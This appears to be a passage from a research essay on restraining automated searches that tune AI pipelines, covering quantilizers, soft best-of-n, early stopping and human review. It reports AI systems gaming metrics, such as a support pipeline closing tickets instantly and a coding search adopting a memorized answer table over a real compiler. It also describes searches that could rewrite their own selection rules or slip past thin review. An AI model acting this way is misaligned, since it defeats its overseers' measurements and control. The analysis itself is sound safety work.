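The team could instead set a satisfactory closure rate and adopt the first candidate that reaches it, an approach Herbert Simon called satisficing. If a tenth of the proposals reach that rate, the first one to do so is a random draw from the top tenth, so the rule is a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. It needs ten evaluations on average, the same as best-of-10, and its picks average the 95th percentile instead of the 91st. But the team has to know beforehand which closure rate a tenth of the proposals will reach. If it sets the threshold at 95 percent, perhaps only instant closing qualifies, and the search will continue until it finds that method.

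MIRI also objects to satisficing because an agent can meet almost any threshold by building a maximizer and handing it the work. A quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. The equivalent in a harness search is a candidate that keeps tuning itself after release. A coding agent that knows the literature on self-improving systems may propose such candidates more often than that.

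Weighted sampling gives every candidate a chance, with better odds for higher scores. In soft best-of-$n$, which Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse, candidate $i$ wins with probability

$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely to win, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches taking the best.

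The scale of the scores matters. Suppose that out of ten candidates, eight each close 62 percent of tickets, one closes 64 percent, and instant closing reaches 99 percent. With $\lambda = 0.1$ per point, the rule picks instant closing 81 percent of the time, so it barely restrains the search. When Khalaf and colleagues tune these rules, they first convert scores into percentiles, which discards the size of the lead. With the ten candidates ranked from 0.1 to 1.0 and $\lambda = 2$, the rule picks instant closing 21 percent of the time.

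They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which takes the best of a random number of candidates. That number is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. With $\mu = 9$, the method scores ten candidates on average and has the same 1 percent cap as best-of-10. This simple rule comes very close to the highest expected score possible for a given departure from the base.

A team can also choose at random among statistical ties, meaning candidates whose scores differ by no more than chance would explain. This works with REUSE because its error budget covers all the candidates in a round, so the guarantee would still hold if the team promoted a random passing candidate instead of the one with the largest measured gain.

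### Whether the base deserves trust

Everything above depends on an invented rate of one harmful candidate in 1,000. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions come from and how to estimate their average error. It also cautions that lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the method fails, possibly without warning. The company would see the closure rate rise each time it lowered $q$, but it would not see the risk growing.

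Measuring the rate takes a lot of reading. To be 95 percent confident that at most one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, staff who can recognize harm would have to read about 3,000 proposals and find no harmful ones. RRSI's critic found no leaked benchmark answers in the 38 candidates of its coding run. Even if the critic never misses a leak, this only shows that the rate is probably below 8 percent. With $q = 0.1$, a rate of 7.6 percent gives a cap of 76 percent.

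The rate of proposals that exploit the metric could easily be high, because the proposer is told to raise the score. A capable coding agent considers many ideas before it writes one down, so its proposals already come from a search. If one in 20 proposals exploits the metric, the cap on the chance that best-of-10 selects such a proposal is 50 percent. Taylor suggests a base that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them, which would suit the company better. The company could build this base from the record of changes that its engineers made by hand, although that record is short and contains few designs that would surprise an engineer.

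Selection changes the share of harmful proposals after the first round, because the proposer reads about earlier winners and builds on them. If the share starts at one in 1,000 and grows by 10 percent per round, the cap over 20 rounds of best-of-10 is 57 percent, compared with 20 percent if the share stays constant. If it grows by 30 percent per round, the cap passes 100 percent in round 14 and no longer limits the risk.

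Harm that arises from a combination of steps is harder still to bound. Suppose the search makes five additions to the customer memory, starting with a note of each customer's product version, and that they are harmless individually but harmful together. At each step, the proposer writes the next addition one time in ten, and that addition scores in the top tenth of its round. Without selection, all five would appear in sequence once in 100,000 runs. With $q = 0.1$ in every round, the cap on the probability of each step is $0.1/0.1$, or 100 percent, so the search may assemble the harmful memory every time.

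MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The probability bound holds if the team chooses only once, among complete histories. The team would let the proposer run many five-round histories with random adoptions, score only the final versions, and pick at random from the top tenth. The memory would then be chosen with probability at most $10^{-5}/0.1$, or one in 10,000. But with random adoption, good changes no longer build on one another, so the search loses most of its usefulness. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* generalizes quantilizing to repeated games and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent, and the memory does harm because its parts work together.

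A less drastic option is to freeze the base. The proposer gets the original harness and its failures, but never an earlier winner, and writes 200 candidates in one batch. A random pick from the top 20 has a 1 percent cap, compared with 20 percent for 20 rounds of best-of-10, which also score 200 candidates. Performance may drop a lot. The proposer in Meta-Harness did much worse when it had only the scores of earlier candidates, and a proposer with a frozen base would have even less information.

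Even with a fixed base, the sampling can fail if many candidates share one exploit. Everitt and colleagues describe a world where one action is honest and many others lead to the same corrupt state, which has a slightly higher observed reward. Soft-max, the rule behind soft best-of-$n$, almost always ends up in the corrupt state because most actions lead there. An agent that quantilizes over the two states instead of the actions picks each state half the time. In the support pipeline, the top ten candidates might be one good troubleshooting prompt and nine rewordings of the instant-closing prompt, so a random pick among them would select instant closing nine times out of ten.

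Their remedy is to sample only among policies that earn their reward in different places. They consider their general version impractical because it must evaluate every possible policy. The company could approximate it by grouping candidates that use the same kind of change to newly close the same tickets, then picking a group at random and a member from that group. In the example, this would cut the chance of instant closing from 90 to 50 percent.

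The rule that makes the random draw also needs protection from the search itself. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor. A search that can edit its own selection rule, as in the preliminary test in *Hyperagents*, could stop drawing at random and take the highest scorer in its first round.

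### What the randomness costs

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind consider satisficers and quantilizers as safeguards for cases in which people can't detect bad behaviour during training. They expect a significant loss of performance, because such an agent plans and acts less well at everything, and conclude that the method will not be worth the lost performance. They add that researchers have tested few ideas of this kind on the most advanced systems, with the exception of MONA, which combines short-sighted training with approval.

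Their objection concerns agents that choose their own actions this way. In a harness search, only the developer's choice of version becomes random, and the adopted pipeline still plans each ticket as well as it can. The loss is then the gap between the best candidate and a random good one, which may be small because so many top candidates are statistically tied.

In the earlier case of eight candidates scored on 200 tickets, luck alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the candidates' true qualities also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and everything is roughly normal, the top scorer scores about 3.5 points above the average candidate but is truly only about 0.6 points better. A random pick from the top four is truly better than average by 0.3 points. Picking at random from the top four therefore gives up 0.3 points per round and lowers the cap on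 the chance of a harmful pick from 0.8 to 0.2 percent.

That is a good trade in one round, but if the gains add up, it could lose 6 points over 20 rounds. The loss is larger if the candidates really differ. With a standard deviation of 5 points in true quality, the top scorer is 6.5 points better than average and the random pick is 3.3 points better.

The argument from ties also doesn't cover the case where the company most needs protection. Instant closing scores 99 percent, a lead too large to be luck, so nothing ties with it and a rule that randomizes only among ties would adopt it every time. To guard against it, the team must sample from the top four however far ahead the leader is. This hurts results a lot if the lead is genuine and helps a lot if it isn't, and the team can't tell which from the score alone.

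Two experiments have measured what softer selection gains or loses, though neither tuned a pipeline. Khalaf and colleagues first made a proxy that was accurate except for the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers to one prompt, where higher scores went with lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ produced answers about 10 percent better than always taking the top-scoring one. They then followed the setup of Coste and colleagues, in which small reward models are trained on preference labels from a larger one. Well-tuned soft selection reached the peak of true quality, which otherwise rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. When higher proxy scores went with lower quality throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the proxy.

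The gain depends on finding that $\lambda$. It should increase only while higher proxy scores still go with higher true quality among the answers the rule currently selects. To check this, the company needs staff to rate a set of candidates that also have proxy scores. Khalaf and colleagues calibrate $\lambda$ once, but the proposals in a harness search change every round, so a setting from the first round may not suit the tenth.

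Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested soft selection on a simulated robot arm. A model proposed 75 short movements at a time, and a physics simulator with deliberately introduced errors scored them for progress and safety. For each error, the table shows the soft setting that did best. Percentages are of 600 episodes per setting.

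| Error in the scoring simulator | Safe completion, top scorer | Safe completion, soft | Safety violations, top scorer | Safety violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7 | 53.0 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8 | 52.2 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5 | 45.8 | 9.8 | 8.2 |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8 percent of the tasks safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3 percent. Soft selection did better than taking the top scorer in every row. But Khattar and colleagues tried four degrees of softness on the same cases, and the best one differed from row to row, so picking the best afterwards overstates the method's benefit. A gap of 4.3 points is also only about one and a half standard errors with 600 episodes on each side. Luck probably explains some of the results in two rows where soft selection with a faulty simulator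 beat even best-of-75 with a perfect one, which completed 49.8 percent safely.

Very soft selection lost most of the gain, as Shah and colleagues predict. A company that guesses how much to soften its selection could easily lose most of it too.

The robot tests also show roughly how quickly the danger grows with batch size. In one analysis, Khattar and colleagues discarded every movement that the noisy simulator predicted to be unsafe and took the best of the rest. Unsafe movements wrongly predicted to be safe were still chosen 95 times with 5 candidates per decision and 161 times with 75. The worst-case cap rises fifteenfold between those sizes, but the measured count rose by a factor of only 1.7. The worst case assumes that unsafe movements always score highest, which was evidently not true in this setting. A harness search whose proposer learns from earlier winners would come closer to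 the worst case than this robot model, which never receives its scores.

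## Stopping the search early

Drawing at random from the top candidates weakens selection within each round, and a team can also weaken the whole search by ending it sooner. Stopping early makes sense if true quality rises with the proxy score at first and falls later, because a search that stops near the peak keeps most of the gain. The support-ticket search might find better troubleshooting prompts in its first rounds, then turn to tricks like instant closing once it runs out of them. But the company watches the closure rate, which keeps rising after the number of solved problems starts to fall.

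### The curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimized answers against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by taking the best of $n$ answers, and tracked how the large model scored the results.

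They measured the amount of optimization by $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where the KL divergence describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it is zero for a single answer and then grows slowly. True quality, counted from the starting point, followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ reaches zero at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance the gain is back to zero, and beyond it the answers are worse than the original model's. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions held when they ran best-of-$n$ up to 60,000.

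Suppose $\alpha$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 1, with quality measured in points of solved tickets. Quality peaks at $d = 2.5$, a gain of 6.25 points, but reaching the peak takes about 1,400 candidates. Searching about 150 candidates gains 6 points and searching six gains 4, so the search can stop well short of the peak with little loss of quality.

The example treats candidates as independent draws, but each round of a harness search builds on the last. Reinforcement learning does this too, and Gao and colleagues found that it follows a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. It also needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach its peak, so the values from one kind of search don't carry over to another. Penalizing divergence only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping early.

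Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. Increasing the optimized model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak. This might mean a stronger proposer needs no earlier stop, but Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose and that the pattern may not hold for models that can.

### What the amount of data adds

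Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how far a search should go when $M$ comparisons went into the proxy. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of the answers suits any given prompt. With a divergence of at most $K$, the gain $\Delta$ satisfies

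$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term matches the early part of the older curve, where quality rises in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. The second term is new. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, the comparisons can't support any further gain. Best-of-$n$ has a divergence of about $\log n - 1$, so the useful number of candidates grows at most roughly in proportion to the data. The benefit grows much more slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the benefit by only 38 percent.

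To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99 for clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 for noisy ones. Plain $\log M$ fitted about as well in several settings, so the experiment is stronger evidence against fast growth than for the square root specifically.

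Their theorem has no downturn. They prove that a proxy that is the best estimate the data allow can nearly reach the limit, and that with such a proxy extra search is useless on average but harmless. The fall that Gao and colleagues observed therefore requires a proxy that misjudges the answers the search moves toward. The closure rate is such a proxy, because it gives the highest possible score to closing instantly.

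### A rule that guarantees no fall

A team can use the curve to decide where to stop only if it can measure true quality. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs less information. The paper treats a reward as a list of numbers, one for each action in each state of a small simulated world. The proxy and the true reward are then vectors, and when the angle between them is zero, they rank every policy the same way. A policy's behaviour is also a list, $\eta$, of how often it takes each action in each state, and its total reward is the dot product of $\eta$ and the reward list.

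Optimization first moves in the direction of the proxy reward, which raises the true reward as long as the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is below 90 degrees. Eventually it reaches the boundary of what any policy can achieve and has to move along that boundary. Its path then turns away from the proxy direction and may start to lower the true reward.

Suppose the next step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy, and the true reward lies within $\theta$ of the proxy. In the worst case the true reward lies on the far side, at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ from the step, and the step lowers it if that sum exceeds 90 degrees. This is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. Since $\cos\varphi$ is the proxy gain per unit of change in behaviour, relative to the steepest possible gain, the rule is to stop at the first policy $i$ for which

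$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

where $J_1$ is the total proxy reward and $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy arrow, leaving out any part that no policy can affect. If $\theta$ is 10 degrees, the search continues until the proxy gain per unit of change drops below 17 percent of the steepest rate. At 30 degrees the threshold is 50 percent, and at 60 degrees it is 87 percent.

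In grid worlds and other small simulations, full optimization lowered the true reward from its peak in 19.3 percent of experiments. The stopping rule always prevented this drop, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule stops optimization as soon as any reward within $\theta$ of the proxy would fall, even though most of the others would still rise and the true reward is usually one of those.

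The rule also needs an upper bound on the angle $\theta$. A bound that is too high stops the search too soon, while one that is too low removes the guarantee, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive trusted evaluations, such as expert judgement. A support pipeline has no exact list of states and actions, so the company could only imitate the rule, for instance by dividing each rise in the closure rate by the share of tickets that the new version handles differently. Closing tickets instantly would score very well on that measure. If staff then found that fewer problems were being solved, the company would know that its bound was too low.

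### When no early phase is safe

Stopping early assumes that the first steps help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that whether they do depends on where the proxy's errors lie. It uses an exact calculation for a system with five possible outputs, scored by two alternative proxies.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
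| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without selection, average true quality is 0.31. Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, which small samples seldom include. Taking the best of eight samples raises true quality to its peak of 0.68. With 100 samples it falls to 0.29, and it approaches 0.10 as output e is selected every time. The proxy score keeps rising, from 0.30 to 0.78 and then 0.95, so it doesn't show when true quality starts to fall.

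Proxy B overrates output a, which the system already produces half the time. Using this proxy to pick the better of two samples cuts true quality from 0.31 to 0.18, and picking the best of eight cuts it to almost zero. Wahi also models a tightly limited prompt search as a single parameter, with a capped range, that shifts probability along one fixed direction. At the largest range, the setting that scores best on proxy A gives a true quality of 0.60, while the setting that scores best on proxy B gives 0.04.

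In the support pipeline, output a could be a reassuring but useless reply that the drafter already sends to half the customers and that usually keeps a ticket closed for 24 hours. The first round would then favour that reply, so it would be best not to run the search at all. Five invented outputs can't show how often real pipelines resemble proxy B, but a team can check for the problem before starting the search by having staff judge a sample of the current version's highest-scoring replies.

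### What happens when tuning runs longer

In *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, Susnjak (2026) ran the prompt optimizer GEPA with budgets of 2, 6, 12 and 24 full evaluations, using five random seeds for each. The prompts were for one real task, in which a small language model read titles and abstracts to decide which papers belonged in a systematic review of software-defect prediction. Susnjak then tested the resulting prompts on held-out papers.

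The untuned program had an F1 score of 0.840, and a budget of 12 raised it to 0.848. A budget of 24 gave a lower average than 12. The direction of these changes fits the curve, but the evidence is thin. At a budget of 12, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.011, which is larger than the whole gain, and Susnjak used the held-out results themselves to identify 12 as the most balanced setting. The results support Susnjak's advice to treat the budget as a setting to be tested, since doubling it from 12 to 24 did not raise the average score.

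The risk is clearer in longer searches on much larger tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would, without adding requirements. An outer loop chose which version of the code to develop further, as in a harness search, but it tuned the code itself rather than the pipeline that writes it.

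Every leading agent scored nearly full marks on the visible tests, but the typical gap between visible and hidden scores stayed above zero throughout the search, and in the worst runs it often widened. On the C compiler task, one search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search later selected a 2,900-line table of memorized answers instead, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

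Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often the agents built features that worked separately but failed together, so the gap partly measures unfinished work. Adding tests that combine features to the visible set cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on a database project but raised it by 25 points on the compiler.

### Signals for stopping

A flat proxy score is a poor signal for when to stop the search. The score from Wahi's proxy A kept climbing long after true quality had peaked. A team needs evidence from outside the score, or a limit that applies regardless of the evidence.

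A widening gap between search-set and held-out scores is the easiest evidence of overfitting to collect, and it would have exposed the memorizing compiler. But stopping when the gap widens can end a search that is still making progress. If the search score rises from 60 to 80 while the held-out score rises from 50 to 60, the gap doubles although the pipeline has improved. A fall in the held-out score is therefore a better reason to stop than a widening gap. Neither signal detects instant closing unless the held-out check measures something closer to solved problems, as the hidden tests in SpecBench did. Stopping decisions also reuse the held-out set, so the team needs another, untouched set for the final evaluation.

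A small number of trusted checks can detect metric exploitation but won't find the peak. Suppose staff judge the earlier example at six and at 150 candidates and measure gains of 4 and 6 points. Fitting the best-of-$n$ curve to these rounded readings puts the peak at about 890 candidates, but the true peak is at about 1,400. If the second reading is 5 points, the estimate drops to about 70 candidates, and if it is 7, the estimate rises to about 28 million. Measuring a solved rate near 60 percent with a standard error of one point takes about 2,400 judged tickets. Fifty tickets per round would still reveal a collapse from 60 to 35 percent most of the time, so a modest supply of staff judgements is better for detecting a collapse than for finding the best stopping point.

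A preset budget can be set without measuring true quality, and the proposer can't influence it. The team can base it on earlier searches of similar pipelines, and the result of Aouad and colleagues suggests a smaller budget when the metric was built from few trusted judgements. However, the budget may be wrong for the current search, and with a proxy like B any positive budget is too high.

The preset budget has an advantage over the other signals in guarding against goal-pursuing structure. The customer memory may raise true quality for a while, so held-out scores and staff judgements might not trigger a stop, but a limit on rounds applies regardless. If the harmful version of the memory takes five successive additions, a search that ends after four rounds can't assemble it one addition at a time. The proposer could still bundle several additions into one candidate, so the limit on rounds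 also needs a cap on the size of each edit, like the one in RRSI.

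## Letting people choose among the candidates

A limit on rounds stops the search without anyone judging what it has found. Another proposal lets software write and test the candidates but requires a person's approval before one replaces the version in use. For example, a support lead can refuse a router that closes tickets before the customer has answered, even if it has the best score and nobody wrote a check against that behavior. The overseer in MONA also judges by looking ahead, but grades single steps during training, while the support lead judges a complete version of the pipeline.

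*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps human design to a minimum. It lets a strong model edit the harness it runs on, starting from almost nothing. Each edit also changes how the model writes the next one.

### Dividing the work

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system much like the support pipeline, in which people approve every change. The system reads the logs of a supercomputing centre's help chatbot and works out which component caused each bad answer. For each change, a reviewer names in advance the cases it should fix and the cases it should leave alone. The team accepts the change only if the first group improves and the second stays stable. The team tested 12 changes and accepted three. Agreement with expert labels rose from 108 to 123 of 150 cases, and from 35 to 40 of the 52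 cases kept out of the design work. But people also wrote the changes, so the study doesn't show how well they filter machine-generated changes. No approved update to the chatbot's documents had yet reached the live service.

In *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), a user building a filter for social media comments picks a mistake to fix. The software then drafts and tests several revised prompts, and the user chooses one of the best.

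Other systems apply different rules to different types of change. In *EvoAgent* (2026), agents can write to long-term memory directly but can only propose changes to skills, the stored procedures that shape which tools they use. The agent in *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) adds notes to a shared handbook and marks them as pending review, while a person must merge any changes to the code. The support company would need to be stricter about memory. Its staff can't read every stored note, but they can review every change to what the pipeline is allowed to store.

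The lightest form of human oversight is a periodic audit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging every change to an agent's skills, rerunning a fixed benchmark from time to time, and reviewing recent additions if performance falls. The support company's memory might pass that audit, since it raises performance.

The table compares the workload for a search of 20 rounds with eight candidates each.

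| Arrangement | What people read | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every adoption | At most 20 changes | A harmful change that looks routine |
| Choose among four finalists per round | 80 candidates | An exploit that all four share, if the reviewer must pick one |
| Review changes to memory, permissions and control flow | Only the changes that touch these | A prompt that tells the drafter to mislead customers |
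| Audit every ten rounds | Two versions, each with up to ten rounds of edits | Anything that does its harm between audits |

Teams may gradually move down this table. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, suggests that people first consider an agent's proposed harness improvements one by one, then let agents add them to a work queue. As confidence grows, agents score their own proposals for risk, cost and benefit, and those with certain scores take effect automatically. At that last stage, the same kind of system that proposed the change also scores its risk, and changes it rates as safe again take effect without a person's approval.

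### How much a choice constrains

Selection can be measured in bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) takes the share $p$ of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved and counts

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

Picking one of four candidates supplies $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If a score first cuts 1,000 candidates to those four, it supplies $\log_2 250$, or about 8 bits. Over 20 such rounds, the score supplies about 159 bits and the people supply 40.

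In these counts, the default is a random draw from the candidates the proposer wrote. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also measures optimization against a default distribution. The choice of default matters here because neither total includes a coding agent's own selection among ideas.

The human share is also an upper limit. *good ai samples*, a page on gwern.net that counts the bits behind AI-made images, notes that people's choices are probably quite predictable and so carry less information. For a reviewer who approves a share $a$ of proposals, the average per decision is at most

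$$-a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

This comes to 0.81 bits at the AskALCF acceptance rate of 3 in 12, and 0.29 bits for a reviewer who approves 95 percent of the time. If the reviewer always takes the finalist with the highest score, the choice adds no information, because the scores already determine it.

The order of the steps matters more than the totals. Suppose again that one candidate in 1,000 is harmful and that harmful candidates outscore the rest. If the reviewer sees four candidates straight from the proposer, the chance that at least one is harmful is 0.4 percent. If the reviewer sees the top four of 1,000, the chance is 63 percent. The reviewer supplies two bits in both cases by choosing one of four.

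The problem gets worse if exploits are more common. If one candidate in 200 is an exploit, all four finalists would be exploits about 74 percent of the time, perhaps four wordings of instant closing. A reviewer who must pick one then adopts an exploit, however carefully they read. Only the right to reject all four helps in this case, even though it adds just a fifth option and raises the maximum information in the reviewer's choice from 2 to 2.3 bits. So people bound the search only if they see candidates before the score has filtered them, or if they can refuse everything they are shown. To show people unfiltered candidates, the company must keep its batches small, since nobody will read 1,000 candidates a round.

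### What reviewers catch

Most of the evidence on reviewers concerns ordinary program code. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging them into the shared code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1 percent said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. If doubts remained, 43.9 percent said they would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4 percent for a human-written one.

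Rahman and colleagues summarize a less encouraging experiment, in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. The experiment varied the revision's complexity and whether its label named a human or an AI author. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If that carries over to harnesses, reviewers are most likely to miss errors in the large, complex candidates that an open search tends to produce. A cap on the size of each edit, like the one in RRSI, would then help reviewers as well as protect the score.

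A candidate's appearance can also mislead the people choosing. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that a measure of redundancy was nearly twice as high in AI-written pull requests as in human ones, yet reviewers wrote about the AI's work in more neutral or positive terms. The paper suggests that reviewers become less vigilant when code looks correct and passes its tests, though a polite comment is weak evidence of a careless review.

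*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes a controlled study of expert developers that is the closest test of deference to a machine's opinion. Reviews written by a language model drew the experts' attention to the places the model had flagged. The experts found more minor problems but no additional severe ones, and they saved no time. The study doesn't show whether a displayed score would steer attention less than a written review does or discourage reading altogether.

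Reviewers also tend to raise different points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers in *Nature*-family journals and found that the points two human reviewers raised overlapped by only 3.4 percent. Papers give reviewers far more to comment on than a harness edit does, so the overlap for edits should be higher, but a second reviewer is still likely to notice things the first one missed.

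The best evidence on letting people choose prompt changes comes from the Promptimizer experiment. Sixteen social media users each built filters in two ways, with an automatic optimizer and by steering and choosing the edits themselves. After three rounds, the two kinds of filter differed by at most 0.015 on any of four performance measures. All 16 preferred choosing the edits, although they found it mentally demanding, and they rated the resulting filters as better than the automatic ones.

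Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for that gap between ratings and results. Users may have fixed the mistakes that mattered most to them, which a test of 100 comments could easily miss, or their own effort may have biased them. It is reassuring for the company that human choice did not measurably reduce performance. But the task was favourable because each user's own labels defined the right answer. A support lead choosing a router does not get to define whether customers' problems were solved.

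### When there is too much to read

A person can stop a bad change only if they read it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company's technology chief had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI.

| Measure | Before | After |
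|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89 percent | 68 percent |
| Share with a written human comment | 39 percent | 21 percent |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19 percent | 84 percent |

The first three rows are relative to early 2025. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully, but they clearly had less time for each change.

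The merge rate stayed flat and the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since reversals miss many defects and all long-term harms. The data come from one company that gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets. A harness search has a further problem, because a version that manages customers to keep them from reopening tickets would never prompt a reversal and so would look like a success.

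Public code repositories show a similar pattern. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did occur. People often took part by steering an agent instead of judging the code themselves. When people do review AI-written code, it takes more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code took 11.8 percent more rounds of review.

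AI developers face the same pressure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and HotHardware reported in June 2026 that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed code change there. Automated review is a useful filter, but a person who approves whatever it passes is leaving the decision to the machine. Shallow review may also erode reviewers' skill. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) proposes a feedback loop in which overloaded reviewers understand less of the code and so review later changes less well. The paper bases this on what practitioners say online and does not measure the effect.

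*The final bottleneck* proposes slowing the inflow of work until people can keep up. The open-source project Pi, for example, automatically closes pull requests from anyone it doesn't already trust. A company can limit a harness search more easily than a crowd of contributors, because it decides how many rounds to run. It can also require candidates to pass a strict test, such as REUSE, before they reach a person.

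### A slower optimizer

One objection is that having a person choose doesn't remove selection on outcomes. A support lead who sees the closure rate each month and keeps whatever raised it is running the same outer loop by hand. A search can also exploit people's weaknesses. If they like confident, tidy changes, the proposer will learn to write those, much as the drafter learned a tone that made customers give up.

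The five-step customer memory from the discussion of quantilizers shows how much slow selection can delay a harmful result. In that example, the proposer wrote the next harmful addition one time in ten. Suppose the lead sees four unfiltered candidates a month and always adopts the one with the best closure rate, and that the next addition wins whenever it appears. It appears in 34 percent of months, so the lead would take about 15 months on average to assemble the whole memory. An automated search with 1,000 candidates per round would almost certainly finish in five rounds, perhaps in one night.

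So a person who chooses only by outcomes eventually ends up with the same pipeline, and the protection has to come from reviewing the changes along the way. The additions arrive months apart, and the lead can read how each version differs from the last. By the third or fourth, the lead can see that the pipeline now stores how often people complain, and can refuse the change regardless of its effect on the closure rate. One refusal only delays the search if the proposer can offer the same idea to a tired reviewer next month. The company can make the refusal permanent by turning it into a rule, such as a ban on storing complaint histories, which removes the idea from the search space.

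I would put more weight on this reply for changes in structure than for changes in wording.

A comparison of two versions clearly shows a new stored field but may not show a slightly more discouraging tone. A reviewer who reads one sample reply will probably find it polite.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The reviewer should see the change itself, the reason given for it, its cost, and any new permissions or stored data. The reviewer should also see how the change compares with both the current pipeline and the last version that someone read in full, because small edits can otherwise add up unnoticed.

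Reviewers should be most suspicious of the stated reason, because the proposer writes it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that people tend to accept detailed, authoritative-looking descriptions of changes without checking them. *Self-Harness* asks for evidence from the system's behaviour instead of the proposer's rationale, and adds that high-stakes changes need a stronger gate than an unchanged pass rate. The list of permissions should therefore come from code that the search can't edit.

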